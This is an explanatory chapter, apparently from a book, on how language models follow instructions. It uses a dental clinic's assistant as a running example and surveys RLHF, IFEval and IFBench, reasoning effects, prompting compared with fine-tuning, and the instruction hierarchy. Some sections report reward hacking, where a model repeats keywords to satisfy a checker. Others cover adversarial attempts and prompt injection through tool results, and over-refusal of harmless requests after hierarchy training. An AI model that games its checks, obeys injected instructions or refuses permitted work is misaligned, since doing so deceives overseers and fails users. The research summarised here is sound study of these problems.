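The reward model's scores translate into a probability of preference:

*P*(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is 73%.

Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many weights. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often (21% against 41%) in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the input. Ouyang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the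 FLAN and T0 data and compared each model with one that had gone through only the first step of InstructGPT's training. InstructGPT won 73% of these comparisons, against 30% for the FLAN version and 27% for the T0 version. The test favoured InstructGPT because the prompts came from the same kind of customers as its training data, though these were also the people who would be using it.

OpenAI describes this training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. Evidence from inside other models fits this description. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors, the lists of numbers that represent a task, from prompts with instructions and from prompts with examples. They added instruction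 vectors from fine-tuned models to the corresponding base models, which had learned only to continue text. In three cases, the base model then did the tasks nearly as well as the fine-tuned model did with the same vectors.

Instructions and examples mostly used different parts of the network. Of the 20 attention heads that mattered most for each kind of prompt, the two kinds shared only seven in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, although for some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers publish a version after each training stage, instruction vectors became more effective after fine-tuning on answers and again after training on preferences. Davidson and colleagues tested simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, on models with at most 8 billion weights, and they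 note that their method could miss some forms of shared representation. Still, their results give the clinic's receptionist some reason to keep both the eight rules and the tagged examples.

### Instructions that a program can check

A *verifiable instruction* is one that a short program can check was followed, such as the clinic's limit of 80 words. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes 25 types, such as including a keyword, using no commas or answering in a given number of paragraphs. Its test, IFEval, has 541 prompts, each with one or more of these instructions. The strict score checks the answer as written. The loose score also counts answers that pass after the program removes bold formatting or an opening line such as "Sure, here it is:". In the first results, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts on the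 strict score, and PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, did so in 43.1%.

The same checking programs can train a model. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step training loop.

1. Software takes an ordinary request and adds up to five or six constraints, avoiding combinations that contradict each other.
2. The model writes 16 different answers to this prompt.
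3. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward for every constraint it meets.
4. The update makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

The method, called GRPO, measures each answer against the others in its group:

*advantage* = (*reward* − *group average*) / *standard deviation of the group*

Suppose a model is asked how to prepare for a dental check-up, in under 80 words and without commas. Its four answers get rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 1 and the standard deviation about 0.71, so the advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely. Nobody has to write a correct answer, which is useful because good answers to such prompts are scarce. When Pyatkin and colleagues gave their prompts to five existing models, the best met all the constraints only 26% of the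 time.

To test whether the skill carries over, they also built IFBench, which has 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. The models trained on IFEval's 25 constraint types and 29 others, none of which appear in IFBench. The table gives scores in percent.

| Model | IFEval, before | IFEval, after | IFBench, before | IFBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (preference-trained version) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
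| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

The training helped with unseen constraints, but all three models still failed more than half of the new test. These results may even overstate how well the training generalizes, because Pyatkin and colleagues chose the 29 extra training constraints to teach skills that IFBench also tests, such as counting and copying. Variety in the training data seems to matter a great deal. Models did worse when the numbers in their training constraints came from a different range than those in the test, for instance when they trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and the test asked for fewer than 20. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ordinary instruction tuning, where training on the full dataset gave better IFEval scores than training on a smaller, carefully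 selected part.

A model can also learn to satisfy the checker while neglecting the task. One prompt asked for the price at which a flower shop would make the most profit, and required certain keywords and at least 972 words. A trained model repeated the keywords throughout its answer. To prevent this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a bonus for answers that a reward model rated highly and a penalty for the rest. The Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, had dropped from 33.5 to 21.3 during the original training. With the new reward, it was 31.6, but the model's IFBench score was only 30, so most of the gain on unseen constraints was lost.

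A short program cannot check some rules, such as the ban on medical advice. *VerIF* (2025) describes training in which another language model, QwQ-32B, judges whether answers follow such rules. The quality of the training signal therefore depends on how accurately QwQ-32B judges them.

Scores on IFBench have risen quickly. In mid-2025, leading models such as Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50%. On Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page, Grok 4.3 now leads with 83.3%, so it still fails about one test in six. Figures from Ai2 (2026), the institute that developed IFBench, put GPT-5.5 at 75.9% in May 2026, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 59% despite ranking near the top in general ability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggests that laboratories concentrate their training on coding and tool use, and that progress there rarely improves precise instruction following. A model with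 a good score may still fail to follow the same rule when it is worded differently, which a later test called IFEval++ measures.

### Does reasoning help?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This helps with mathematics and code, but several experiments found that it makes models worse at following instructions, even though they can use it to go through the rules one by one.

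Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave models the same prompts with and without a request to reason step by step in *When Thinking Fails*. On IFEval, reasoning lowered the scores of all but one model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2% and DeepSeek-V3 from 85.2% to 84.3%. Li and colleagues read the answers and found that reasoning helped with structured formats and unusual requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on content and missed a simple limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule.

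In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 23 reasoning models on MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems with one to three verifiable constraints each. The best model, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints in only 50.7% of cases. Among the models they trained themselves, Qwen2.5-7B improved its average score on mathematics tests from 13.6 to 23.1 after learning from long worked solutions, but the rate at which it met all the constraints fell from 16.0% to 7.9%.

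One possible explanation is that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. When Fu and colleagues repeated the constraints at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, though the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The rise in compliance fits this explanation, but repeating the constraints might also help when the reasoning is short.

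In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) switched the built-in reasoning of five Qwen3 models on and off while keeping the prompts and training fixed. On IFEval, reasoning lowered the share of prompts with every constraint met by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but 10 to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. Reasoning raised the pass rate by 5.3 points for constraints that need planning across the whole answer, such as counting or coordinating its parts. It lowered the rate by 8.5 points for constraints on exact form, where one stray punctuation mark counts as a failure. Longer answers accounted for much of that drop. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss was about 2 points.

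Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so we should expect a split in those results. Four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family were a fairer test. All four showed the same split, and three did better overall with reasoning on.

The harm therefore seems to come more from what training rewards than from reasoning itself. Fu and colleagues trained their models to solve problems, with no reward for obeying constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues did reward this, and their models that started from base versions and reasoned before answering scored 47 to 54% on IFBench, higher than the three models in the table. However, *ReasonIF* (2025) tested openly available models on instructions about the reasoning itself, such as reasoning in a particular language, and even the best complied less than 25% of the time.

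### Requests the rules don't cover

Suppose a patient asks the clinic's assistant for a letter to her employer confirming that she was at the dentist on Tuesday morning. None of the eight rules mentions letters. The model will still answer, and its answer depends largely on its *trained defaults*, the behaviour that training has made likely when the prompt leaves a question open.

InstructGPT got these defaults from a fairly small group of people. Ouyang and colleagues say the model reflects the preferences of their labellers and researchers, and don't claim that it reflects broader human values. The researchers guided the labellers with written instructions, feedback and informal conversations. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the defaults didn't only reflect the tastes of the original 40 labellers. But OpenAI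 recruited both groups through similar channels, and other people might have chosen differently.

Companies now publish the default behaviour they want from their models. OpenAI's Model Spec separates rules that no prompt can change from defaults that a developer or user can change. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should generally help with requests that a system prompt neither mentions nor excludes, using its judgment about what fits the spirit of the prompt. Both documents describe intended behaviour, and only testing can show how closely a particular model matches it.

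By that standard the assistant should probably help with the letter, since a dental clinic would normally want to. However, the calendar shows only that the patient had an appointment, so an honest letter can't confirm that she came. Rule 4 also leaves a privacy problem, because it requires a name and date of birth only for booking, moving or cancelling. A model that follows it literally might write the letter for anyone who claims to be the patient. A more cautious model might ask for identification first, or refer the person to the front desk.

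The receptionist can't tell from the eight rules which of these will happen, and the model's behavior may change when the supplier switches models. A ninth rule sending all requests for letters to the front desk would override the default, but the receptionist would have to anticipate such requests to write it.

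## What a prompt can teach compared with retraining

The receptionist could write a ninth rule about letters in a minute, and the assistant would have it from the next message on. The supplier could instead fine-tune the model on a few hundred letters that the clinic has already sent. Models learn different things from a prompt than from fine-tuning, even when both contain the same information.

### The same facts by two routes

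A fair comparison needs facts that were not in any model's original training data. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on documents containing such facts with putting the same documents in its prompt. They checked which of several possible answers the model gave the highest probability.

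One set of facts came from Berglund and colleagues, who had described the "reversal curse", in which a model fine-tuned on "A is B" often can't get from B to A. Their data consists of one-sentence descriptions of invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For one group, the name always came before the description in training, and the test gave the description and offered four names. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero, although guessing would have given 25%. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model was right almost every time.

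The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because of a second group of celebrities, whose names appeared both before and after their descriptions. It had learned to produce those names after a description, so it assigned them higher probability whatever the description was. Fine-tuning makes the later words of a sentence more probable given the earlier ones. For the first group, it trained the model to produce Daphne Barrington's film after her name, but not her name after the film. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use it to find either one from the other.

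Prompting also did much better than fine-tuning on simple logic with made-up words. After reading that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, the model had to choose among six statements about troff and yomp, such as "All troff are yomp" or "No yomp are troff". Fine-tuning on 69 examples of this type gave results above chance, possibly because some valid conclusions resemble familiar word patterns. Prompting had a smaller advantage on reversed comparisons, such as inferring from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. The nonsense words may be part of the reason, since prompting also did much worse on the celebrity test when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the names with nonsense.

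The largest test used material closer to what a business might want to teach a model. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented ones, and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. Prompting did moderately better than fine-tuning overall, and its advantage was clearest on reversals and chains of reasoning. Fine-tuning did better here than in the celebrity test and reversed some relations correctly. A model that has read "birds include eagles" and also that eagles have wings can use the fact about wings as further evidence that an eagle is a bird. Neither method did well on categories for which the articles gave only one fact.

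These results come from one family of models. In a smaller version, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting did worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including the chains of reasoning. For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the documents interfered with one another as the prompt grew.

Fine-tuning's weakness comes partly from the training text, which can be improved. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the documents in its prompt and write rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, which they added to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data worked better than ordinary fine-tuning and, in many cases, better than prompting. If the clinic's supplier wanted to train a model on which dentist does what, the data should therefore include both "Dr Osei does root canals" and "For a root canal, see Dr Osei".

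### When there are more examples

People also want to teach models tasks, such as tagging messages, as well as facts. For tasks, the choice between prompting and retraining depends heavily on how many worked examples there are. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemma 2 models to compare the two methods, and a combination of them, on 23 reasoning tasks that were hard for models in 2022. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

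| Method | 9 billion weights, 30 examples | 9 billion weights, about 150 | 27 billion weights, 30 examples | 27 billion weights, about 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 57.1 | 56.6 | 64.6 | 64.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 52.8 | 69.7 | 62.6 | 72.6 |
| Both | 68.7 | 78.7 | 72.3 | 81.8 |

Prompting was slightly ahead at 30 examples but did not improve with another 120, while fine-tuning kept improving. For the combined method, Bornschein and colleagues trained the model on sequences of several examples followed by a new question, and put examples in the prompt again when they used it. With about 150 examples, the 9-billion-weight model trained this way also beat a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much more powerful model, 78.7% to 76.6%.

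The number of examples fine-tuning needed to overtake prompting varied by task and was sometimes as low as ten. On a second set of 11 language tasks, most with 50 examples, the two methods performed about equally well. The comparison is also a little unfair to prompting, because the prompts generally contained examples without the written instructions that a person would normally include.

Early models could fit only a few dozen examples into the context window. In 2024 Agarwal and colleagues used much larger windows to try hundreds or thousands of examples, which they called *many-shot* learning. They found that performance on difficult tasks often kept improving as they added examples. In one task, the model reads a string of 20 zeros and ones and has to write "Even" or "Odd" for each digit. Bornschein and colleagues repeated this task with Gemini 1.5 Pro and confirmed that more examples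 helped, but with 100 examples the model labeled every digit correctly in only about 20% of the strings. So adding examples can keep helping a prompted model for longer than the table suggests, depending on the model and the task.

### Tasks that no prompt can teach

Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, derive two limits on prompting from the Bayesian account of in-context learning. One follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies a task's prior probability by the evidence. If the prior is zero, the result is zero however many examples the prompt contains. A prompt can therefore select among behaviours that training made possible, but a substantially new behaviour requires changing the weights.

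The other limit concerns mixtures of tasks. Genewein and colleagues trained small networks on coin flips, with a new coin for each sequence and every bias equally likely. An ideal predictor for such data gives the next flip a chance of heads equal to

(*heads so far* + 1) / (*flips so far* + 2)

A prompt of 100 flips with 20 heads prepares the predictor for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Its prediction for heads becomes 21/102, or about 0.21. In a second job, the coin has either a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, and the predictor isn't told which. After five heads and no tails, it is almost certainly the 80% coin, so the best prediction is about 0.80. With no prompt, the predictor gives 6/7, or 0.86, after those five heads. If a prompt of ten heads and ten tails comes first, it gives 16/27, or 0.59, because the prompt has taught it to expect a fair coin. A longer prompt only makes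 the predictor more certain of a single bias, but this job requires it to consider two. Fine-tuning could teach the networks the two-coin job, but prompting could not, even with *soft prompts*, which are lists of numbers that software optimises and nobody could type.

These limits are much harder to locate for a large language model, because nobody has a list of the tasks implicit in its training text. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it may be difficult to say what would count as substantially new. A large model can also read a sentence explaining that there are two coins, which a network trained only on flips can't. The theory gives a reason to expect that some tasks can't be taught by any prompt, but we still have to test prompts to find out which.

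### Learning from a manual

Many businesses would rather give a model their manual than a set of examples. CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) tests whether a model can work from such material. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts, including the laws of a fictional country, the rules of new games and manuals for unfamiliar products. Experts invented the material, altered real material or chose obscure material. Without the contexts, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks, so any success with the contexts could hardly come from what it already knew.

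In one task, the context is the technical documentation for a fleet of delivery drones. The model has to turn an operator's requests into commands, using only functions in the documentation, and to refuse unsafe requests while offering a safe alternative. An operator wants drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and demands a function that skips the safety checks. No such function exists, and Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it. But its alternative left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four requirements and failed the task.

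Experts wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no requirements for each task. Another language model checks the answer against them, and the task counts as solved only if the answer meets them all. Dou and colleagues tested ten leading models, which solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best, with 23.7%. The models did worst on tasks that required finding a pattern in data or working inside a simulated environment, solving 11.8% on average. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that required applying laws and regulations set out in the context.

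A low score can hide answers that are mostly right. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.6% of the tasks, because a task counts as solved only if every requirement is met. If its errors had been spread at random, it would have solved only about 1% of tasks with 17 requirements, so the errors must cluster in certain tasks. The strict score is right for some purposes, such as planning a drone flight, where taking off without clearance is a failure even if the rest of the plan is perfect. For a first draft that a person will correct, 76% may be the more useful figure.

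Zhong and colleagues also looked at 281 tasks in which the model had missed exactly one requirement. In about three-quarters of them, the missed requirement was a local rule about the answer, such as a prescribed label or the order of steps, rather than a fact. Across the benchmark, 95.5% of such rules could be traced to the context, but only 23.3% could be inferred from the user's question. The models often didn't treat these rules as requirements, even when the context contained them.

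This suggested a remedy that needs no retraining. The model first lists every rule in the context that its answer must obey, then writes a draft, checks it against the list and repairs it. GPT-5.1 solved 28.1% of the tasks this way, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 16.1% to 22.3%. Lists from other tasks gave worse results than no list, and a general instruction to criticise the draft brought no gain with the same amount of computing. So the benefit came from writing down each task's own rules. The method takes several calls to the model instead of one.

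All ten of Dou and colleagues' models date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. Newer scores are hard to compare with theirs unless the same model does the checking. Dou and colleagues used GPT-5.1, whose verdicts agreed with two other models' more than 90% of the time. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) used GPT-5.4, and the five models it checked scored between 1.7% and 6.6%. GPT-5.4 itself scored 3.7%, mainly because of format errors. The paper suggests that GPT-5.4 may also be a stricter judge.

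Everyday material is also difficult for models. *CL-bench Life* (2026) has 405 tasks based on things like group chats and scattered personal records, and the best of ten models solved 19.3% of them. A clinic's knowledge is often similarly scattered across old emails and notes on the staff-room wall, so it is worth turning it into a short, orderly document before giving it to the assistant.

### Letting software improve the prompt

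Fine-tuning has had a practical advantage over prompting because software does the adjusting. Software can now adjust prompts too, and *GEPA* (Agrawal et al., 2025) describes one method for doing so. Applied to the clinic's message tags, the method would work roughly as follows.

1. The supplier collects past messages with the tags that the staff want, and sets some of them aside for comparing prompts.
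2. The model tags a few of the other messages with the current prompt. The software records its output, its reasoning and a comment on each mistake.
3. A language model reads this record and rewrites the prompt to prevent the mistakes.
4. The software tries the new prompt on the same few messages. If it does better, the software tests it on the messages set aside and adds it to a pool. Otherwise it throws the new prompt away.
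5. The software picks a prompt from the pool and repeats the process until the budget runs out, then returns the prompt with the best overall score.

Suppose the assistant tags "The wire on my son's brace is cutting his cheek" as routine, and the comment explains that the clinic sees such patients the same day. From this one mistake, the rewritten prompt might gain a rule that anything cutting the mouth is urgent, which would cover many future messages. Reinforcement learning, such as the GRPO method that trains models on checkable constraints, would give the same mistake a low reward and would need many more attempts to adjust the weights usefully.

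A prompt that is best on average may do poorly on one kind of message, such as messages about children. In step 5, GEPA therefore keeps prompts that do best on at least one example, even if their average is lower, so that later rewrites can build on what each does well.

Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat GRPO by up to 20% while using up to 35 times fewer trial runs. This is strong evidence for improving the prompt first when trials are expensive or examples are few. It doesn't show that a prompt would stay ahead with unlimited training, and Bornschein and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it would. The method also needs a trustworthy score. It can improve tagging because the staff know the correct tags, but it has much less feedback on a rule like "Give no medical advice" until someone has judged many replies.

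### What each route costs

| | Prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| To start | Written instructions, perhaps a few examples | Usually dozens to hundreds of examples and a training run |
| Each call | The model reads all the material again | A shorter prompt, and often a smaller model |
| To make a change | Edit the text, effective from the next request | Prepare new data and train again |
| To undo a change | Restore the old text | Restore the old weights, or train again to remove one lesson |
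| How long it lasts | As long as the text is in the prompt | As long as that model is in service |
| Who can do it | Anyone with access to the instructions | Someone with data, skill and a model that allows it |

A long prompt adds to the cost of every call, so the total grows with the number of calls. If the clinic put a 10,000-token handbook in the prompt and the assistant wrote 200 replies a day, the model would process two million tokens of handbook every day, most of them irrelevant to the patients' questions. A fine-tuned model doesn't need the material it has learned to be in the prompt. In Bornschein and colleagues' 11 language tasks, a model with 9 or even 2 billion weights that had been through the combined training often matched or beat a prompted one with 27 billion, usually with less than half as much text in the prompt. The saving could pay for the training at a company with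 millions of messages a day, but probably never would at a clinic.

Most of what the clinic needs fits in a prompt. Opening hours, the dentists' specialities and the rule about letters are short and may change. A model fine-tuned in the spring would keep recommending a dentist who left in June. Patients will also ask about these facts in many different ways, and prompting handled that kind of variety best in Lampinen and colleagues' tests. The three tagged messages belong in the prompt too, with a sentence explaining what the tags mean.

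Retraining is worth considering if the clinic joins a chain of 300 practices that has years of correctly tagged messages and wants a small, cheap model to sort all its messages. It may also be the only way to teach the model a skill it lacks. Suppose the dentists want the assistant to read their handwritten charts, which use a private shorthand. The receptionist should first put a key to the symbols and a few sample charts in the prompt. If the model still misreads the charts, a longer explanation is unlikely to help, and the supplier will need several hundred charts with correct transcriptions and a model it can fine-tune.

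## Which instruction wins when instructions conflict

Suppose a patient writes to the clinic's assistant: "Please cancel my appointment on Thursday. Answer in Spanish, and don't ask me to confirm." Rule 5 of the receptionist's prompt requires the assistant to confirm before it cancels anything. The model receives the two instructions in the same string of tokens and can't obey both. Model makers try to settle such conflicts by training the model to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, an order of priority among the sources of instructions in a prompt.

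### The order of priority

OpenAI trains its models to give the highest priority to the system message, followed by the developer message, the user's messages, and tool results. In the clinic's case, OpenAI's rules come first, then the receptionist's rules, then the patient's requests, and finally any text in the calendar or on the opening-hours page. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor. The developer wants the tutor to help without giving away answers, but a student asks for just the solution to an equation. The model should factor the equation and leave the last step to the student.

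The idea comes from *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which compared the language models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges. Operating systems solved that problem by giving programs different levels of access, but models often gave a stranger's text the same weight as the developer's. This matters because any outside text a model reads, such as a web page or an email, can carry hostile instructions.

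A model that ignored every user instruction would be useless, so Wallace and colleagues distinguished compatible instructions from conflicting ones. A car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but it shouldn't sell a car for a dollar. For compatible instructions, they split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, put the pieces at different levels, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. The trained model was 63% better at keeping its system prompt secret. It was also over 30% more resistant to attempts to bypass its safety training, even though the new training data hadn't covered such attempts. But it sometimes refused harmless requests.

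OpenAI later added a developer level to the original order, between system and user. User instructions outrank OpenAI's defaults but not its fixed rules. In an example from OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, the model should generally roast a user who asks for it, despite a default policy against abuse.

### Narrowing the set of answers

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, turn this order into an exact rule. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible answers, and let *C*ᵢ be the answers that satisfy source number *i*, counting from the highest priority. The model should work down the list and narrow the set at each source:

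*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets have at least one answer in common

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they have none

The symbol ∩ stands for the answers that belong to both sets. A source that would leave no acceptable answer has no effect. If the patient has already given her name and date of birth, the rule works like this:

| Instruction | Compatible with the set so far? | Answers that remain |
|---|---|---|
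| OpenAI's system message | Yes | Everything OpenAI allows |
| The receptionist's eight rules | Yes | Answers under 80 words that ask for confirmation before cancelling |
| The patient: answer in Spanish | Yes | The same, in Spanish |
| The patient: cancel without asking | No | No change |

The assistant should therefore ask in Spanish whether the patient really wants to cancel. The table treats the patient's two requests separately. If they formed a single set *C*₃, as in a literal reading of the formula, the conflict over confirmation would also rule out the request for Spanish.

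To apply the formula, a model must identify which answers belong in each set, and that can be the hardest part. If the patient had written "I'm sure, just cancel it", a model could treat that as confirmation and cancel at once without breaking rule 5, but a model that reads rule 5 as requiring a separate question would ask again. The receptionist could remove the ambiguity by writing that the assistant must repeat the date and time and wait for a yes.

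Ranking the sources also doesn't help when two of the receptionist's own rules conflict. Guo and colleagues tell a model that checks answers to let the later of two equally ranked instructions replace the earlier one. The assistant should trust the calendar about which times are free, even though tool results rank low, because the receptionist gave the calendar that authority in rule 3 by telling the assistant to offer only free times. A note in a calendar entry that says "no confirmation needed" has no such authority.

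### A learned priority

An operating system enforces privileges in code, so a program without permission to delete a file can't delete it. A language model has only the markers between messages and what it learned about them in training. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available models on 41 pairs of incompatible rules about wording, format and style, such as past against present tense. Every model followed the rules at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When the system message required one thing and the user another, the models followed the system message anywhere from 10% of the time, for Llama-3.1-8B, to 96%, for the best model.

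They also put both instructions in the user's message to measure the effect of the system role. Moving the first instruction into the system message made Gemma-4-31B 45 percentage points more likely to follow it, but made Llama-3.1-8B 29 points less likely to do so. The move made almost no difference to Gemma-3-27B, probably because its template merges the system text into the user's turn.

Researchers can change which instruction a model prioritizes without changing its weights. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined one failure in which the model attended mainly to the user's instruction instead of the system's. They then strengthened the information that certain attention heads took from the system text and weakened what those heads took from the user's. In one set of formatting conflicts, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance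 with the system message from 6.8% to 83.5%. A message's priority therefore depends on how strongly its text influences the model's computation, and nothing in the model guarantees that the system text will have more influence.

### IH-Challenge

Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, designed IH-Challenge as training data for the hierarchy. It follows three principles.

1. The tasks are easy apart from the conflict, such as answering only "Yes" or "No". A failure then usually means that the model followed the wrong instruction, and not that the task was too hard.
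2. A short program can grade every answer, whatever the conflicting message contains. This avoids relying on another language model's judgment.
3. No shortcut earns a high reward on every task. A model could otherwise learn to refuse whenever it sees the word "password", so some tasks include a password that isn't confidential and count a refusal as a failure.

During training, a second model writes lower-priority messages designed to make the first model break its rules, and adapts them as the first model improves. Reinforcement learning rewards the first model's answers when they pass the program's check. In March 2026, OpenAI published the results for GPT-5-Mini, a small model from a generation it has since replaced.

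| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Correct in developer–user conflicts | 83% | 95% |
| Correct in system–developer conflicts | 86% | 86% |
| Chat win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Scores on difficult science and mathematics questions hardly changed, so the main decline was in everyday conversation. The model also improved on conflicts that no program can grade, which suggests that it learned more than a few formatting tricks, but it did not improve on conflicts between system and developer messages.

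The third principle was important. When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks that penalize needless refusals, average robustness rose slightly further, to 95.7%, but the model's helpfulness score on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A model can therefore score high on robustness and still refuse too much.

The clinic's problem is a developer–user conflict. If ten patients a week asked to skip the confirmation, a 5% failure rate would mean one unconfirmed cancellation every two weeks. The real rate would probably be lower, because the test conversations came from people who were trying to make earlier models fail. Determined people can still get the trained model to break its rules. In a separate test, 127 paid testers succeeded in 11.7% of tasks, compared with 36.2% for the original model. Their success rate was 7.1% when a second copy of the trained model checked the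 first copy's answers.

### Failures in older models

Two earlier studies found much weaker hierarchies, but newer models have superseded all the ones they tested. In *IHEval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 3,538 examples of nine tasks, including translation, extracting verbs and guarding a password. They compared each model's normal score with its score when a lower-priority message conflicted with a higher-priority one. GPT-4o did best, but its score still fell from 91.9 to 70.0. Qwen-2 72B, the best openly available model, fell from 87.6 to 47.8, and Llama-3.1-70B fell from 92.3 to 14.0.

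The models also responded to tone. In a classification task, their average score rose from 25.9 to 47.0 when the higher-priority instruction had the stricter tone and fell to 21.5 when the lower-priority one did. Zhang and colleagues then added a paragraph explaining the order of priority to the system message. Llama-3.1-70B improved only to 17.1, and GPT-4o got worse at task execution and tool use.

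Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, used simpler conflicts, such as a system message that asks for at least ten sentences and a user who asks for fewer than five. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of constraints and swapped which constraint came from the system, which made 1,200 prompts. The six models they tested followed the system's constraint in only 9.6% to 45.8% of cases on average, and the responses seldom mentioned the contradiction.

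Geng and colleagues also put both constraints in the user's message and attributed them to people or sources of different standing. The table covers only answers that followed exactly one of the two constraints, and gives the percentage that followed the higher-ranking one.

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | Scientific journal over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
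| Qwen-7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

For every model, all three social cues worked better than the message roles. Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn such cues from the vast amount of ordinary text used in pretraining, but encounter the roles only later. But each constraint was paired with each label in turn, so a model that ignored the labels would score about 50%. The CEO's authority barely moved Qwen-7B from that baseline, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern's instruction more often than not. Only majority support clearly swayed all three models. The experiment also never tested a social cue in a user's message against a rule in the system message, so it doesn't show which would win.

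### IH-Benchmark

More recent models do much better, though unevenly. In July 2026, *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,688 scenarios, 2,323 of which contained a conflict. In some conflicts, the user's instruction contradicted the system prompt, as in the clinic example. In others, a tool returned text containing an instruction that the user had never given. The table shows the percentage of conflicts in which the model followed the higher-priority requirement.

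| Model | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

When instructions didn't conflict, the models passed 96.6% of the system–user scenarios and 98.3% of the tool scenarios, so the conflicts caused most of the failures. Newer models have since replaced the strongest ones tested, but many products still run on older or cheaper models. A supplier that chose Grok 4.20 because it obeyed system prompts could easily have missed its weakness with tool results.

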